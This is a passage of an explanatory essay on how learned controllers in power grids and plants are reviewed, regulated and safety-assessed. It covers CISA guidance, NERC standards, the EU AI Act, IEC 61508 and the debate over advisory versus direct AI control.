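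Accident reports are good at exposing interactions that nobody thought to test. The X-15's designers had no reason to simulate a wingtip experiment that interfered with the flight controls, and FirstEnergy's staff did not expect a backup server to take over a stalled program. Engineers can now turn these sequences into tests, for example by replaying the Spanish voltage rise to a learned grid controller in simulation, or by freezing its alarms while lines fail. Failing such a test would be a good reason not to install the controller, although passing would show only that it can handle past accidents.

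Investigators will need better records if the controller learns online. They can read the setting of an overvoltage relay after a blackout, and the X-15-3 aircraft carried instruments that recorded its controller's changing gains. But a neural network that has updated itself since the accident no longer has the weights it had at the time. Investigators will be unable to reproduce what it did unless the operator has saved its weights and inputs from the minutes before the failure.

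## Reviews, official guidance and standards

Accident reports don't show how many learned controllers exist or how carefully engineers have checked them. Systematic reviews help a little. Reviewers search research databases with a fixed query, keep the papers that meet stated criteria, and count what those papers contain, so their counts omit controllers that run in plants but aren't described in any published paper.

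### What two reviews counted

In 2016, Muccini, Sharaf and Weyns reviewed research on self-adapting physical systems in *Self-Adaptation for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They browsed journals and conference proceedings by hand, then searched four databases for papers that combined terms like "cyber-physical" with terms like "architect". They kept 42 peer-reviewed studies published since 2006 out of 1,103 candidates. The MAPE loop appeared in 60% of the 42 studies. Energy was the largest application area, at 24% (about ten studies).

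The evidence in these studies was thin. Muccini and colleagues found that 68% of them gave no assurance that the system would work as intended, while 21% supported their claims with simulation. For evaluation, 64% used an illustrative example, 3% used case studies, 2% used prototypes and 2% used experiments, while 12% had no evaluation. One study is 2.4% of the 42, so the figures for case studies, prototypes and experiments can each represent only about one study.

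Only 7% of the studies used control theory, the field that produced the stability proofs for adaptive controllers. But the search was for papers on software architecture, so it would have missed most of control engineering. The 68% figure therefore describes software researchers and is weak evidence about the people who design governors.

Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, looked specifically at learning in MAPE loops. They searched three databases for papers up to May 2020 with "learn" and either "adaptation" or "self" in the title or abstract. The search returned 6,709 papers, many of them on unrelated topics such as self-study in education. Two researchers screened 420 papers in four batches, comparing their selections until they no longer disagreed, and one of them then screened the rest. They kept 109 papers, of which 33 were about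 cloud computing and 16 about cyber-physical systems.

Learning supported the analysis stage in 83 papers and planning in 57, with some overlap, but execution in only one. The most common combination of methods included online learning, whereas in the industrial deployments engineers mostly retrain a model and install the new version.

Gheibi and colleagues don't report a share of papers with guarantees that could be compared with the 68%. They found that most of the 109 papers they reviewed didn't discuss their own limitations and that only 21 discussed open challenges. One of the 21 mentioned guarantees on the results of learning, and one mentioned oscillations in the early stages of learning. This doesn't show that oscillation is rare, because a test on a short scenario may end before any oscillation appears. The number of papers also can't be read as a number of deployments, because the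 review accepted anything from a simple scenario to a real-world case study.

Both reviews predate language-model planners and most of the industrial trials. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a more recent systematic review that found dozens of documented improvements over existing practice in energy systems. Those improvements are in performance. A forecast can be more accurate on average without any guarantee about its worst error.

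CSIS also cites an International Energy Agency survey of grid operators, in which 70% reported using AI for asset management and planning but only 23% used it in daily operations. Daily operations include load forecasting, so the share that lets AI control equipment must be smaller.

### The security agencies' advice

Official guidance shows what experts consider prudent, and law shows what operators must do, but neither measures how safe a controller is. Both are still worth reading closely because regulators and insurers will probably judge operators by them.

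The most detailed guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure security agency, was one of nine agencies from seven countries that wrote it. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary.

CISA's guidance tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. Problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The guidance doesn't forbid direct control, but where AI changes the control logic, it suggests using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person should step in. It is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

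CISA also wants operators to set their own thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to make sure that either conventional automation or manual control can take over. It wants testing to start on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then to the live plant.

CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms an AI system raises with the number of real problems. For example, software that checks a plant every five minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks would produce about 1,050 false alarms a year. If the plant has ten real faults a year and the software catches them all, more than 99% of its alarms are still false.

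The guidance is less clear about learning in service. It recommends refining models continuously with new plant data, but also validating them in simulation before deployment. Engineers can do both by using a frozen model and replacing it from time to time with a newly validated one. A controller that updates itself while running the plant uses each new set of weights without validating it first, so this advice would more or less rule out unrestricted online learning.

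### Rules that bind

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024. The white paper is advisory, but NERC's reliability standards are mandatory and apply to a control centre whether or not its software learns. They require certified operators in the positions that run the grid, a backup for the control centre's functions, and a yearly test of the plan for using that backup. Since the 2003 blackout, NERC has also added a rule that software must warn operators if their alarm system fails. A learned component that replaced the alarm system would need the same kind of monitor.

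The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law and treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether this includes an ordinary learned controller is debatable. The Act's definition of a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers people or property, which could include a learned dispatcher. But its preamble describes the infrastructure category as systems that protect the infrastructure and aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. That seems to exclude a dispatcher, which the infrastructure needs in order to function.

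The Act allows covered systems to exercise direct control under certain conditions. A person must be able to override the system or stop it in a safe state, which on a grid means handing over to a fallback controller. Developers must test the system against measures they define in advance, and the system must keep logs, which would help accident investigators. Developers in this category generally assess their own compliance.

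The Act is unusual in addressing online learning directly. Developers must reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer specified and documented at the first assessment don't. This exemption resembles projection in adaptive control, but the Act doesn't specify how developers should show that every controller in the permitted range is safe.

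These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so operators should check the date in the current law. Under the original text, most systems already in service are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) says the audit covers gas, water and electricity. According to WXXI News, utilities increasingly use AI for inspecting facilities, modelling outages and customer service, and the commission will use the reports to decide what rules it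 needs.

Connecticut may follow. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned its utility regulator for an inquiry into each AI system, including the level of human oversight. Inventories like these could supply the number of learned controllers in service, which accident investigations lack, but only if the reports distinguish software that advises from software that acts.

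| | Binding? | Direct control by AI | Human oversight | Fallback | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | No | Limit it without a human in the loop | People involved in critical decisions | Conventional or manual control | Test equipment first, live plant last |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | Allowed under conditions | Power to override or stop | Robust design, which may include backups | Against measures set in advance |
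| NERC reliability standards | Yes | No separate rule for AI | Certified operators | Backup control functions | Yearly test of the backup plan |
| New York order | Yes, for reporting | No limit announced | No requirement announced | No requirement announced | No requirement announced |

### Functional safety and learned components

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose failure could hurt people. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

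Showing this by running a controller is impractical, because demonstrating level 1 at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours (34 years) of operation without a dangerous failure.

IEC 61508 applies failure rates to hardware, which wears out at random, but not to software. Software given the same inputs in the same state fails the same way every time, so the standard prescribes how to develop it. Engineers write down the requirements, trace each part of the program to one of them, then review and test it. A neural network can't be traced like this because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, and against software that reconfigures itself while running.

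ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle the first, which might include a very small and fully analysed model. The second needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and no adequate methods are known for the third. The evidence needed also depends on how a system uses the AI, and is much stronger for a network that carries out a safety function than for one that is separate from that function.

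The report describes architectures like those in the theory of backup controllers, including a supervisor that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits. It sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to add them. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for infrastructure.

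In practice, engineers usually keep the learned component out of the safety function, as they did at Yokkaichi. This is sensible, but the learned component can still affect safety by triggering the shutdown system more often.

A shutdown system that fails on one demand in 200 is within level 2 for equipment that rarely has to act. If the process reaches its limit once a year, an accident happens every 200 years on average. If a learned controller pushes the process to its limit ten times a year, the average falls to 20 years, even though the shutdown system has not changed. Engineers would have to reassess the system, because the standard's figures for rarely used equipment apply only up to one demand a year. A company that reports steam savings should also report how often its interlocks acted before and after it installed the controller.

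### Advice or direct control

CSIS reports that many grid operators are sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and would keep it in an advisory role. A dispatcher may know things the software doesn't, such as that a crew is working on a line or that a sensor has been unreliable all week. A dispatcher can also be held responsible for a decision.

Supporters of direct control reply that human approval can be weaker than it looks. A dispatcher who had to approve a plan every five minutes would face 288 a day. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the dispatcher would see a dangerous one about every three and a half days, after hundreds of good ones. CISA favours human oversight but warns that people who rely heavily on AI lose the skills they need when it fails. Supporters of direct control therefore consider software that checks every command against verified limits more dependable than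 a tired person.

That reply relies too much on the limits being "verified". The limits depend on the accuracy of a model and a state estimate, and a person with separate information can sometimes notice when those are wrong. A proof for one controller also does not cover several controllers acting on the same grid, as in RAND's simulation.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because much of the benefit doesn't need direct control. CSIS estimates that congestion on American transmission lines costs over $20 billion a year, and recommends using AI to estimate how much power a line can carry in the current weather, which a dispatcher can treat as advice. Virtual power plants are harder to supervise because they combine thousands or millions of batteries, car chargers and thermostats. Nobody can approve each command, so people can only set the limits and watch the total.

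For supervisory control, where decisions can wait a few minutes, it seems reasonable to require both human review and software limits until operators have better evidence. They could collect some now by recording every recommendation they reject and simulating what would have happened. If most of the rejected plans would have caused trouble, the reviewers are preventing accidents. If operators never reject anything, either the software is very good or nobody is checking carefully. Including a few deliberately bad plans in simulator training would show which.
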